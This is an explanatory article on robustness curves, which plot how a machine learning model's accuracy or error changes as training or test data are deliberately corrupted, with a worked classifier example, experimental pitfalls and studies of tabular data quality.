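# Robustness curves: how model accuracy falls as data get worse

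## What is a robustness curve?

A robustness curve is a graph of how well a machine learning model performs as its data get worse. A machine learning model is a program that has learned from examples to predict something, such as whether a patient has a disease or what a house will sell for. To draw the curve, a researcher damages the data on purpose in controlled steps, measures the model's performance after each step, and draws a line through the results. This deliberate damage is called corruption. The horizontal axis shows how severe the corruption is, for instance the share of values deleted from a table. The vertical axis shows performance, most simply measured as accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct.

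The curve is a function that assigns a performance A(s) to each severity s. The value A(0) is the clean baseline, the performance on undamaged data. A single accuracy figure from clean data gives A(0) but not the rest of the curve.

The accuracy gap between two models on clean data can grow or shrink as the data get worse. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) compares two versions of a model for tables of data, a standard one and one with shared weights (weights are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). On Adult, a dataset of census records, the standard version led by half a percentage point when the data were clean. Its lead grew to 3 points with 20% label noise (wrong answers attached to examples) and to 5 points when the models were trained on half the examples, but noise in the features erased it. On another dataset, Vehicle, a lead of 31 points on clean data shrank to 15 with feature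 noise.

Two models can also swap rank as the data get worse. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, tested image classifiers against small pixel changes chosen to cause mistakes. When each pixel could change by at most 1/255 of its range, one model misclassified 38% of images and another 43%. At 8/255, the first misclassified 92% and the second 73%. Of 22 papers on such attacks from three leading conferences, 12 gave results for only one severity. This practice has continued, and Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argued in *Adversarial Frontiers* that "robustness is a function, not a point".

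### Damage in training and damage in use

A model learns from a training set of examples. Each example has features, which are the inputs (such as age and blood pressure), and a label, which is the correct answer. The researcher then measures the model's performance on a test set of examples not used in training, because the aim is to predict well on new cases.

Damage can enter at either stage. Test-time corruption affects the data that a finished model has to judge. The model f stays fixed, and if c(x, s) stands for the features x after corruption of severity s, the curve for accuracy is

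A(s) = probability that f(c(x, s)) = y,

where y is the correct answer. Training-time corruption affects the data from which the model learns. Here every point on the curve belongs to a different model, the one that came out of training at that severity, and the test set normally stays clean.

*FlagGAM* (2026) has a test-time curve, for which each model is trained once on clean data and then tested on tables with 25% or 50% of the entries blanked out. *TabICLv2* (2026) has a training-time curve, for which the researchers replaced between 0% and 50% of the training labels with random ones. *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance* (Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues, 2022) tests 15 algorithms under both arrangements and a third in which the training and test data are equally bad.

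That third arrangement can give surprising results. Quinlan's 1986 paper *Induction of Decision Trees* reports an example with decision trees, which are models that reach an answer through a series of simple questions. A correct tree built from clean data did worse on heavily corrupted cases than an imperfect tree built from similarly corrupted data. Cleaning only the training data can therefore reduce accuracy if the model will be used on dirty data.

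Five kinds of damage account for most robustness curves on tables of data:

- Noise adds random errors to the features, as an imprecise instrument does.
- Missing values are gaps, such as those that a failed sensor or a skipped survey question leaves behind.
- Outliers are values far outside the usual range. For a test of the model TabPFN, *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* created them by multiplying table cells, each with a probability of 2%.
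- Wrong labels are incorrect answers in the training set. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, mention medical datasets in which the treatment a doctor chose stands in for the diagnosis.
- Fewer training examples leave the model with less to learn from, even if every remaining example is correct.

The first three can occur at either stage. The last two affect training, since a wrong label in the test set distorts the measured accuracy but doesn't change the model. The word "robust" is also used more broadly. Balendran and colleagues sorted 274 medical studies and found eight meanings, including stable performance when a model is used on a different population of patients.

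### A small classifier

An artificial example allows exact calculation. Suppose a population contains two equally common classes, ill patients (y = +1) and healthy patients (y = −1). Each patient has two features, x₁ and x₂, such as two laboratory measurements. Within each class, the features are independent and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean y and variance 1, so ill patients' measurements scatter around +1 and healthy patients' around −1. The classifier adds the two measurements and predicts the sign of the sum. If a patient's measurements are 1.3 and −0.4, the sum is 0.9 and the classifier predicts +1.

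To find the accuracy, take an ill patient. Means add, and so do the variances of independent quantities, so the sum x₁ + x₂ is normal with mean 2 and variance 2. Its standard deviation is √2. The classifier errs when the sum falls below zero, which lies 2/√2 = √2, or about 1.41, standard deviations under the mean. Write Φ(z) for the normal cumulative probability: the chance that a normal quantity with mean 0 and variance 1 comes out below z. Then

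accuracy = Φ(2/√2) = Φ(√2) ≈ 0.921.

Healthy patients are the mirror image, so the clean baseline is 92.1%.

No other rule does better on these data. A given pair of measurements is e^(2(x₁ + x₂)) times as likely to come from an ill patient as from a healthy one. That ratio exceeds 1 exactly when x₁ + x₂ is positive, so the classifier always picks the more likely class. Its 7.9% error rate on uncorrupted data comes from the overlap between the two groups.

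The other reference line is the chance level, the performance of a model that ignores its inputs. With two equally common classes, chance is 50%. The classifier starts 42.1 points above chance, so a fall of 10 points removes about a quarter of the accuracy it gains from its inputs.

A robustness curve can fall below the chance level. Quinlan corrupted 551 chess positions, each described by 39 yes-or-no attributes, by replacing a growing share of the attribute values with random ones in both the training and test data. The error rate rose to 30.3% at a noise level of 40%, then fell to 25.9% when every value was random. By then the algorithm found no attribute worth using and assigned every position to the more common class. At intermediate noise levels, it had still used patterns that were almost useless on new positions.

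### Measures of performance

Accuracy misleads when one class is rare. Suppose that only 1% of the patients in the example are ill and the classifier stays the same. Its accuracy is still 92.1%, but a model that calls everybody healthy now scores 99%. The F1 score is better suited to such cases. It combines precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, with recall, the share of positive cases that the model finds, in their harmonic mean:

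F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The classifier's recall is 92.1%, but its precision is only 10.6% because false alarms among the many healthy patients far outnumber the true alarms. Its F1 score is 0.19.

Many studies of tabular data report AUC, the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the rate of correct alarms against the rate of false alarms as the alarm threshold changes. AUC equals the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, and it is 0.5 for a model that ignores its inputs. In the example, the score is the sum x₁ + x₂. The difference between an ill patient's score and a healthy patient's has mean 4 and variance 4, so the AUC is Φ(4/2) = Φ(2), or 0.977. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so damage that preserves the order doesn't change it. If a faulty instrument adds 1 to every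 measurement, all sums rise by 2 and the AUC remains 0.977. Accuracy, with the classes equally common again, drops to 74.9% because half of the healthy patients now score above zero. For this kind of damage, a robustness curve would be flat if it plotted AUC but steep if it plotted accuracy.

When the model predicts a number instead of a class, the usual measure is mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predictions and true values. For example, errors of 1 and 3 give (1 + 9)/2 = 5. Lower is better, so the curve rises as the data get worse. Without using its inputs, a model gets the lowest error by always predicting the average of the true values. That error equals the variance of the true values, which is therefore the chance level.

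Some papers plot or tabulate the drop from the baseline instead of the performance itself. With half of the test entries missing, *FlagGAM* lost an average of 0.039 AUC, and XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, lost 0.056. A model that loses less can still end with a lower score if it started lower, so the paper lists the absolute values separately.

### Origins

The learning curve, the older of the robustness curve's two predecessors, plots performance against the number of training examples. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) traces the idea to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 described how many repetitions a person needs to memorize longer and longer series of nonsense syllables. The English term dates from 1903. Frank Rosenblatt used it in 1958 to describe how the perceptron, an early neural network, progressed during training, rather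 than how more data affected it. A modern learning curve, read from right to left, is a robustness curve because it shows how performance changes as training examples are removed.

The second ancestor comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay reliable when some of the data are bad. In 1960 the statistician John Tukey compared two measures of the spread of a set of numbers, the standard deviation and the mean deviation (the average distance from the mean). On clean normal data the standard deviation is better. The mean deviation has an efficiency of 88%, so it needs about 14% more data for the same precision. Tukey then mixed in a small share of values from a normal distribution three times as wide. A share below 1% was enough to make the mean deviation the better choice, which surprised most statisticians at the time (Gerstenberger and Vogel, 2014, *On the Efficiency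 of Gini's Mean Difference*).

Around 1970 Tukey proposed the sensitivity curve. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, gives the formula. Let T be an estimate calculated from n − 1 values, and add one more value x:

SC(x) = n × (T with x − T without x).

For the ordinary average, this equals x minus the old average, a straight line that rises without limit. For the median, the middle value, the curve levels off. The horizontal axis here shows the value of a single added point, whereas Tukey's 1960 comparison varied the share of bad values, as many robustness curves do today.

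Machine learning researchers made such measurements well before the result had a name. Quinlan's table of error rates, for example, has twelve noise levels. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed the term "robustness curve" for a plot of error under the worst possible change of a given size. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had earlier defined robustness to random noise separately from robustness to the smallest change that flips an answer.

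### Different curves under one name

Later work uses the term for plots of quite different quantities. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, use it for error under random noise. Hamza (2026), in the R package *TrustworthyMLR*, provides a "robustness decay curve" that compares a model's predictions before and after noise is added.

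| Source | Vertical axis | Value at severity zero | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Göpfert and colleagues | Share of cases that some change within the limit turns into errors, plus existing errors | Clean error rate | Rises |
| Scionis and colleagues | Share of cases that stay correct under the strongest attacks tried | Clean accuracy | Falls |
| Levene and Harris | Bound that the mean squared error respects with 95% probability, divided by the clean error | About 1 | Rises |
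| Hamza | Closeness of predictions on noisy inputs to predictions on clean inputs | 1 | Falls |

Readers have to check what the vertical axis measures before comparing two robustness curves. For the same model, worst-case curves are steeper than random-noise curves, because a change chosen to cause errors does more harm than a random one of equal size. Dividing a model's error by its error on clean data can also make a less accurate model look better. A model whose error rises from 0.01 to 0.03 reaches a value of 3, while one whose error rises from 0.10 to 0.20 reaches only 2, even though its error is much higher throughout.

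Curves like those in Hamza's package need the most care. The function takes only a model and its inputs, not the correct answers, so it can measure how much predictions change but not whether they are right, although the manual describes the plot as one of model performance. The manual's example is a function that returns 5 for every input, which gets a perfect robustness score. Similarly, a model that calls every patient ill would score 1 at every noise level while its accuracy stayed at 50%. Göpfert and colleagues avoid this confusion by calling a plot of changed predictions a margin curve, which starts at zero however many errors the model makes on clean data.

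## How is a robustness curve made?

A researcher makes a robustness curve in eight steps, and a wrong choice at any of them can distort the result.

1. Split the data into a training set and a test set before damaging anything. Suppose that the corruption adds a copy of every row. If the copying comes first and 80% of the rows then go into the training set, about 80% of the test rows have an identical twin there. A model that memorizes its training rows gets those right, so performance appears to improve as the data get worse.
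2. Choose a corruption and its severity levels. With too few levels, a sudden drop can go unseen. When Budach and colleagues deleted training values from a table of telephone customers, one method, a support vector machine, dropped sharply only after more than half of the values were gone. Levels of 0%, 25% and 50% would have missed the drop. The researchers used eleven levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.
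3. Choose where the damage enters: the test data, the training data or both. The choice should match the expected problem. A sensor that may fail next year calls for test-time corruption, while careless labeling of old records calls for training-time corruption. A curve for one case can be far too optimistic about the other.
4. Corrupt the data so that each level adds to the one before. Cells that are blank at 10% should stay blank at 20%, with others joining them. If the program picks new cells at each level, a higher level may happen to spare important cells that a lower one hit, and the curve gets bumps that have nothing to do with severity. Budach and colleagues avoided this by fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's sequence of random choices. The software library *PuckTrick* (2025) has an "extended mode" that adds errors only to untouched data.
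5. Train a new model at every level if the damage is in the training data, and keep the same model if it is only in the test data. Preparatory steps such as scaling should learn from the training set alone. Tuning should follow the same rule at every level.
6. Score the predictions against correct labels, even if the experiment is about wrong ones. Errors in the test labels make a good model look bad.
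7. Repeat the experiment with new random seeds, because a single run may owe its result to a lucky choice of cells.
8. Plot the mean at each level with an interval for its uncertainty, and add the chance level as a reference line. Without the interval, a random wobble can pass for a trend.

### Scaling and tuning

Many methods need features on a common scale, so a scaler subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. In the example with two laboratory measurements, an instrument that adds 1 to every reading cuts accuracy from 92.1% to 74.9%. A scaler fitted on the damaged test set would subtract the extra 1 along with the mean, and the curve would stay flat at 92.1% however large the fault became. A clinic that sees patients one at a time couldn't make this correction, because it has no damaged batch from which to calculate a new mean. Imputers, which fill in missing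 values with estimates, can leak information from the test set in the same way. If the system in use does rescale whole batches, the test should include that step, and the description of the curve should mention it.

Tuning means choosing settings that training doesn't learn, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. Suppose a model with fixed settings scores 90% with undamaged training data and 86%, 82% and 78% at three increasing levels of damage, and that retuning would add 3 points at each damaged level. A researcher who retunes only at the last level gets 90%, 86%, 82% and 81%, so accuracy seems to level off. Retuning at every level gives 90%, 89%, 85% and 81%. Both this curve and the one with fixed settings are legitimate. The first shows how well a team could do if it adapted to the damage, and the second shows how well it would do if it didn't notice.

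Budach and colleagues left most settings at their software's defaults, so their curves are consistent across levels of data quality, although a tuned model might lose less accuracy.

### Wrong labels in the test set

With two classes, a prediction matches the recorded label if both are right or both are wrong. If a is the model's true accuracy and e is the share of test labels that are wrong, with the wrong labels falling at random, then

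measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

For the small classifier, 20% wrong test labels lower the measured accuracy from 92.1% to 75.3%. Wrong labels can also lower the clean baseline. Budach and colleagues cite an audit by Northcutt and colleagues that estimated an average of 3.3% wrong labels in test datasets. At that rate, the small classifier's measured accuracy would be 89.4%.

When the training labels are damaged in the same way as the test labels, the curve can fall and then rise again, as it did for all algorithms in the experiments of Budach and colleagues. The rise is an artifact of scoring the model against damaged labels. If every label in both sets is reversed, for example, the model learns the reversed rule and scores 92.1% against the reversed test labels, but it gives the right answer for only 7.9% of patients.

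### The same rows at every level

Suppose that corrupting a test set of 1,000 rows lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 88%. The model now gets 30 rows wrong that it used to get right and 10 rows right that it used to get wrong, so it loses 20 correct answers overall. Is this fall larger than chance would produce?

Because the test rows are the same at both levels, each row has its own change: −1 if the model lost it, +1 if it gained it and 0 otherwise. With b losses and c gains among n rows, the standard error of the fall, which measures its typical random variation, is

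√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(40 − 0.4) / 1,000 ≈ 0.63 points.

The 2-point fall is 3.2 standard errors. If there were no real effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about once in 700 experiments.

A researcher who treats the two accuracies as results from independent samples gets a different answer:

√(0.90 × 0.10/1,000 + 0.88 × 0.12/1,000) ≈ 1.40 points.

Now the same fall is only 1.4 standard errors, which chance would produce about once in seven experiments. The paired calculation is more precise because 960 of the rows didn't change, so their difficulty cancels out. With new test rows at each level, the researcher would need about five times as many to match that precision.

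Changing which rows are tested can also bias the curve. If a program deletes every test row with a missing value, the rows that remain at high severity may be unusually easy or hard. The curve then reflects both the damage and the change in test rows.

Repeated runs address a different source of uncertainty, the randomness in corruption and training. If the results of five runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% interval around their mean extends 1.2 points to each side. The Error Sensitivity Profile, a method for summarizing a model's response to errors, uses 30 runs, which would narrow the interval to 0.4 points on each side for the same standard deviation. Both figures assume that results vary roughly normally between runs. If all runs use the same test set, the interval leaves out the uncertainty from having only those test rows, no matter how many runs there are. Using a new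 split of the data for each run varies the test rows too, but the splits overlap and are not fully independent.

Budach and colleagues averaged five runs per setting, which is few for their least stable cases. With wrong labels, the results of neural networks and support vector machines varied greatly from seed to seed on some datasets.

### When accuracy can't fall

When one class is rare, a model can also get a flat robustness curve by always predicting the common class. If 84.5% of patients are healthy, a model that calls every patient healthy has 84.5% accuracy at every severity of damage, because its predictions don't depend on its inputs.

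When 84.5% of patients are healthy, the best rule for the two laboratory measurements predicts illness only at a higher sum, and its accuracy is 94.9%. If growing damage to the training data eventually leads the algorithm to call everybody healthy, accuracy falls by 10.4 points to 84.5% and then levels off. The model then keeps 89% of its original accuracy but finds no ill patients.

A researcher can detect this failure by calculating F1 for each class and averaging the two values. For the model that calls everybody healthy, F1 is 0.92 for the healthy class and 0 for the ill class, an average of 0.46. Budach and colleagues used this average for classification. They also drew two reference lines, one for always choosing the majority class and one for guessing at random in proportion to the classes. In the example, random guessing has a lower accuracy (73.8%) than always choosing the majority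 class but a higher average F1 (0.50), so which baseline is better depends on the measure.

### Jenga and later tools

*JENGA* (Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann, 2021) presents an open-source library that automates much of this procedure for test-time corruption. Its three building blocks are tasks, which contain a dataset and a model; corruptions, which damage data; and evaluators, which repeatedly corrupt a copy of the test set and record the model's performance. The corruptions imitate faults that the researchers had seen in live systems, such as swapped columns or durations recorded in milliseconds instead of seconds. In one real case, an engineer replaced missing ages with zeros, and the model treated those people as toddlers.

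Jenga offers three ways to choose which rows to damage, borrowed from the theory of missing data. The choice can be completely random, depend on another column or depend on the damaged value itself. Incomes, for example, could be missing equally often for everyone, more often for young people or more often for people with high incomes.

In a demonstration, Schelter and colleagues trained a model on clean census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They then removed 1%, 10%, 50% or 99% of the values from one column of the test data at a time, repeating each setting ten times. Missing values in the column for type of employer had almost no effect on AUC, while missing values in the marital status column had the largest effect of the four columns tested. The curve can therefore look very different depending on which column has missing values.

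A second experiment tested whether automatic data checks would catch harmful errors before they reached a model. Of 250 random corruptions, the checks caught 88 that cut the model's AUC by more than 3%. They also flagged 39 that did little harm, let 75 harmless ones through, and missed 48 harmful ones. One of the missed corruptions multiplied most of the star ratings in a set of product reviews, which the checks didn't detect because nobody had specified the expected range.

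Later software gives the researcher finer control. Calgo-Lab's *tab_err* lets the user separately set the type of error, the mechanism that selects the cells and the share of the column to damage. *CURED* (2026) presents an interactive demonstration built on this package and says the package's error models generalize the theory of missing data. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) criticizes Jenga and similar benchmarks for typically injecting simplistic faults.

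### Damage in training, in use or in both

Jenga does not change the training data. Mohammed, Budach and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of data quality on machine learning performance on tabular data*, compared all three placements of the damage for 19 algorithms for classification, regression (predicting a number) and clustering (sorting rows into groups without labels). The study began as a 2022 preprint by Budach and colleagues, which used nine datasets. By 2024 the team had added gradient boosting, which builds a series of decision trees that correct one another's errors. Naumann (2024), in *Data Quality in the Age of AI*, counted 3,780 experiments.

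The study varies six dimensions of data quality. Missing values lower completeness, errors in the inputs lower feature accuracy, and errors in the labels lower target accuracy. Using several names for the same thing, such as "New York" and "NY", lowers consistent representation. Duplicate rows lower uniqueness, and class balance falls as one class increasingly outnumbers the others.

For classification, the 2022 preprint used three datasets with between 1,000 and about 7,000 rows: credit records, a survey on contraception and the telephone customers. It reported these patterns:

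| Damage | Training data only | Test data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values, marked with a placeholder | Small decline, with one exception | Fast decline, to below the majority-class baseline | Less harm than in test data only |
| Wrong feature values | Little effect at first, then often a steep fall | Steady, roughly straight decline | Similar to training only; linear models do better |
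| Wrong labels | Mostly under 10% loss of F1 with up to 20% wrong | Apparent decline only, from faulty scoring | Decline, then an artificial rise |
| Several names for one thing | Little effect | Slight, slow decline | Less harm than in test data only |
| Duplicate rows | Little effect, except on the smallest dataset | Little effect | Little effect, except on the smallest dataset |
| Unequal classes | Decline toward the baseline when extreme | Depends on the dataset | Similar to training only |

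Missing values show most clearly why the placement matters. Budach and colleagues marked each gap with a value outside the normal range, such as −1 for an age. A linear model trained on complete data multiplies this −1 by its weight for age, as if it were a real age. A model trained on data that include the placeholder can learn to treat it differently. The researchers found no significant loss in classification when less than 40% of the training values were missing. They suggested that such gaps could even help prepare a model for later data if nobody knows how to fill in the missing values there.

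The same pattern was stronger in regression. Missing or inaccurate features did the most harm when they appeared only in the test data, and placeholders not seen in training harmed linear models most. Random forests, which average many decision trees, were the most robust overall, though not against wrong target values. Clustering has no separate training stage, so the distinction between training and test data doesn't apply.

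Some of the study's curves need careful reading because the horizontal axis shows measured quality instead of the amount of damage. If a program renames 60% of the "New York" entries "NY", the column is as inconsistent as it was at 40%, because changing the smaller group to match the larger one takes the same number of corrections. At 100%, the column is consistent again. The plotted lines therefore run forward and then backward. For wrong numerical values, the study scales the noise to the column's mean, which is one of several possible units.

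### Cleaning the two sets differently

Real data already contain errors, so teams usually clean the data before use. If a team later changes its cleaning program without retraining the model, the training data and the new data no longer match. Nevin, Lees and Groth (2025), in *The effects of mismatched train and test data cleaning pipelines on regression models*, measured the consequences on two datasets with natural errors. One task was to predict people's ages from census records, and the other was to predict Airbnb rental prices.

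For the rentals, the researchers combined seven treatments of missing values, seven of outliers and two of duplicates into 98 cleaning pipelines. They trained three types of model on each cleaned training set and tested every model on all 98 versions of the test set. They repeated this for 20 splits of the data, using the same splits for all three types. Including the census task, they trained about 6,000 models.

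How the test data were cleaned often mattered more than how the training data were cleaned. With gradient boosting, every model scored higher on rental test sets with incomplete rows removed than on those with missing values filled in by estimates. But on the census data, the test set with incomplete rows removed gave the worst scores. This may be because missing values help to predict age, for instance if retired people leave their occupation blank.

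The pipelines also changed the test data, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of cleaning on the model. Some pipelines removed rows, and some replaced extreme values of the rental prices that the models had to predict. A higher score can therefore mean that the remaining cases were easier. Nevin and colleagues suggest that the altered data were easier to model.

They also found that matching the training pipeline to the test pipeline was rarely best. For random forests, a different training pipeline did better for 93 of the 98 test pipelines, and 87 of the 98 comparisons between the matched and the best pipeline showed a statistically significant difference. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if all 98 training pipelines were equally good, a mismatched one would still do best about 97 times out of 98 by chance. The significance test has a similar problem, since it compares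 the matched pipeline with a winner chosen from the same results. Only six training pipelines were ever best, which hints at a real advantage, but all the comparisons reused the same trained models. A fairer test would pick the winner on some splits and measure its lead on others. For gradient boosting, the differences weren't significant even without this correction.

The study more firmly supports testing competing models on the same data. With one training pipeline for the rental data, random forests beat gradient boosting on every version of the test set. But gradient boosting scored higher on some test sets with incomplete rows removed than random forests did on any test set with missing values filled in by estimates. If two teams each tested one model and cleaned their test data differently, comparing their scores could therefore rank the models in the wrong order.

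## How does noise in the inputs lower accuracy?

Suppose that the instrument behind the first laboratory measurement wears out. Every reading of x₁ now contains a random error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The second measurement, x₂, stays accurate, and the classifier still predicts the sign of x₁ + x₂. For an ill patient the sum still has mean 2, but its variance rises from 2 to 2 + s². The accuracy becomes

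A(s) = Φ(2/√(2 + s²)).

At s = 2 this is 79.3%, which is 12.8 points below the clean baseline of 92.1%.

The curve starts almost flat because the variance grows with the square of s. An error with s = 0.1 raises the variance from 2 to 2.01 and lowers accuracy by 0.05 points. The curve then steepens before leveling off toward the chance level of 50%, because a large error in x₁ dominates the sum and leaves even the accurate x₂ with little effect on it.

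### Avoidable and unavoidable loss

A better rule would rely less on the bad instrument. With noise in x₁, a given pair of readings is e^(2(x₁/(1 + s²) + x₂)) times as likely to come from an ill patient as from a healthy one. The best rule therefore multiplies x₁ by 1/(1 + s²) before adding x₂. At s = 2 the multiplier is 1/5. The weighted sum for an ill patient then has mean 1/5 + 1 = 1.2 and variance 5/25 + 1 = 1.2, so the accuracy is Φ(1.2/√1.2), or 86.3%. For any s,

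best possible accuracy = Φ(√(1 + 1/(1 + s²))).

The fall of 12.8 points at s = 2 thus has two parts. The best possible accuracy drops from 92.1% to 86.3% because the noise destroys information that no rule can recover. These 5.8 points are the unavoidable loss. The other 7.0 points are the avoidable loss, which occurs because the classifier still gives x₁ as much weight as before.

| Noise in x₁ (s) | Unchanged rule | Best rule | Unavoidable loss | Avoidable loss |
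|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1% | 92.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 90.9% | 91.0% | 1.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 1 | 87.6% | 89.0% | 3.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 2 | 79.3% | 86.3% | 5.8 points | 7.0 points |
| 4 | 68.1% | 84.8% | 7.3 points | 16.7 points |

Nearly all of the accuracy loss is unavoidable under light noise, because the best multiplier is still close to 1, but most of it is avoidable under heavy noise. The best rule's accuracy never falls below 84.1%, which is the accuracy from using x₂ alone.

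A steep curve alone doesn't prove that a model is fragile. If both instruments have errors with s = 2, the classifier's accuracy falls to 73.6%, a loss of 18.5 points. The whole loss is unavoidable because the two readings are equally unreliable, so the best rule still weights them equally, as the classifier does.

The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier. In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) used it to calculate the highest possible accuracy for classifiers that must withstand every small change to an image, including changes chosen to cause mistakes. This requirement makes the classes overlap more, much as noise widens the two bell curves in the example. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the limit was 67.49%, and the best method in 2023 reached 62.84%.

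With real data nobody knows the exact distributions, so the split between the two losses is harder to measure. One practical approach is to train new models on data with the same noise. If one of them beats the old model by 4 points on noisy test data, the old model was at least 4 points below the best possible accuracy. The gap may be larger, because an even better model may exist.

### Units of noise

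In the example, s is measured in standard deviations within each class. Most noise tests instead use a feature's standard deviation over the whole dataset, which also includes the difference between the classes. For x₁ this is √2, so s = 2 corresponds to noise of 1.41 whole-dataset standard deviations.

Levene and Harris raised the noise from 0 to 1 feature standard deviations in steps of 0.01, and varied the probability that a value receives any noise from 25% to 100%. They fitted their curves with the Gompertz function, an S-shaped growth function. The two settings aren't interchangeable, even when the average noise variance is the same. In the small classifier, for example, accuracy is 88.9% with noise of s = 2 in a quarter of the x₁ readings, but 87.6% with noise of s = 1 in all of them.

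Engineers often give the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB):

ratio in dB = 10 × log₁₀(variance of signal / variance of noise).

At 20 dB the noise's standard deviation is 0.1 times the signal's, at 10 dB it is 0.32 times, and at 0 dB the two are equal. A higher number means cleaner data, so a curve plotted against decibels runs in the opposite direction to one plotted against the amount of noise. A program that calculates signal power from the average squared reading instead of the variance will add too much noise when the mean isn't zero. For body temperatures with a mean of 37 °C and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, noise at 10 dB should have a standard deviation of about 0.16 °C, but a program that doesn't subtract the mean would make it about 12 °C.

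Standard deviations are a poor unit for noise in lopsided data, such as debts that are mostly small but sometimes huge. A few large values inflate the standard deviation, so noise of that size overwhelms the small values. Quantile noise avoids this by shifting a value's rank. PiML's *Robustness*, a page in the guide to a Python toolbox for testing models, gives an example with ten values: 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 40, 40 and 50. The last 3 has quantile 0.7, since 70% of the values are no larger. Adding noise of 0.12 gives 0.82, which the program rounds to 0.8. The value at that quantile is 40, which replaces the 3.

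The standard deviation of these ten values is 19. Raw noise (PiML's term) of 0.1 standard deviations would typically move the 3 by about 2 and would turn the 1 negative about 30% of the time. Quantile noise returns only values that occur in the data, but it can move a value across a wide gap, such as from 3 to 40.

### Two kinds of noise, two verdicts

The choice between raw and quantile noise can change which model looks more robust. Shen, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a framework on tabular synthetic data generation*, trained three XGBoost models on simulated credit data. The first used 100 trees with a single split each, the second used 100 trees with up to two splits in a row, and the third used 300 trees with up to five. Their AUCs on clean test data were 0.767, 0.772 and 0.744, respectively. The third model had an AUC of 0.979 on its training data, so it had memorized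 much of that data.

The researchers made ten noisy copies of the test data at each noise level and averaged the results. Under raw noise, the two smaller models showed no significant difference. Under quantile noise, the two-question model fell below the one-question model as the noise increased. A third method, which adds noise to a few underlying factors and then reconstructs the features from them, also showed a difference between the two. The largest model did worst at every noise level under all three methods.

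This doesn't show that quantile noise is the better test. As Shen and colleagues point out, the same setting can produce different amounts of noise under different methods, so the curves may differ because of the amount of noise as well as its kind. Even between two versions of quantile noise, a setting of 0.1 shifts a value by up to 5 percentiles in PiML but by up to 10 in the researchers' comparison of noise sizes. Raw noise has a clearer fault, because it can produce impossible values. So can the third method, which gave some of the simulated customers a negative number of credit inquiries.

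### Impossible rows

Noise can also combine values that never occur together. Suppose two features, such as a customer's bills in consecutive months, each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99. The difference between them normally has a standard deviation of 0.14. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each feature raises that to 0.72, about five times as much. Many of the noisy rows don't resemble any real customer, so the curve partly measures the model's accuracy on inputs far from its training data.

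*Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations* (Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) therefore gave the noise the same correlations as the data. In its dataset of credit card customers in Taiwan, for example, if one bill rises, the next tends to rise with it. Correlated noise changed the predictions of three models on this dataset by 12% to 17% more than independent noise did, because independent errors in related features partly cancel. The small classifier behaves the same way. Over all patients, x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.5, since illness raises both. Independent noise of s = 1 in both readings lowers accuracy to 84.1%, and noise with a correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 81.4%.

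Independent noise is more realistic than correlated noise when the inputs come from separate instruments, because each instrument makes its own errors. The strange rows that result are the ones the model would receive in practice. Correlated noise is better for testing how the model treats cases that differ slightly from known ones.

Whole numbers and categories need their own rules. If a program adds noise to the number of late payments and rounds the result, any error below 0.5 disappears. With a standard deviation of 1 and noise of 5%, almost no value would change, and the rounding alone would make the curve flat. Prakash R and colleagues increased the noise for such features.

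To add noise to a categorical variable, PiML selects a share of the rows and redraws their values in proportion to how common each category is. If category A makes up 30% of the data and 30% of the rows are redrawn, only 21% of the A rows change, because the other redrawn A rows draw A again. *Robustness Testing of Machine Learning Families using Instance-level IRT-Difficulty* (Fabra-Boluda, Ferri and colleagues, 2022) redraws a share of 1 − e^(−ν) at noise level ν, so a level of 0.2 redraws 18% of the rows, some of which keep their category. Levene and Harris don't add noise to categories, arguing that changing a value such as a person's gender completely alters the meaning of the record.

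Redrawing treats all categories as equally far apart. Prakash R and colleagues measured the distance between two categories by the difference in their average outcomes. In the Taiwanese data, 23.5% of customers with a university education defaulted, compared with 25.6% of those with a high school education, 19.7% of those with a graduate degree and 7.7% of the rest ("others"). A small change can therefore turn "university" into "high school" but not into "others". The method also allows only combinations of categories that appear in the training data. Its weakness is that it would treat two groups as close even if they had the same default rate for unrelated reasons.

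### The case for small noise

Prakash R and colleagues argue that robustness tests should use only small noise. A good model has learned how the outcome depends on the features, so its predictions should change when the features change a lot. A model whose predictions hardly change may have learned too little.

The strength of this argument depends on what the noise represents. For a patient with readings of 2.5 and −0.5, the odds favor illness by about 55 to 1 if both instruments are accurate, but they are even if x₁ contains noise with s = 2. If the noise is measurement error, the patient and the correct label stay the same, and adding a lot of it is a fair test when the instrument can fail badly. But if the noise represents real differences between patients, the correct label may change too, and scoring against the old label would then penalize a model for a correct prediction. PiML's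 test assumes that the label never changes, which is safer when the noise is small.

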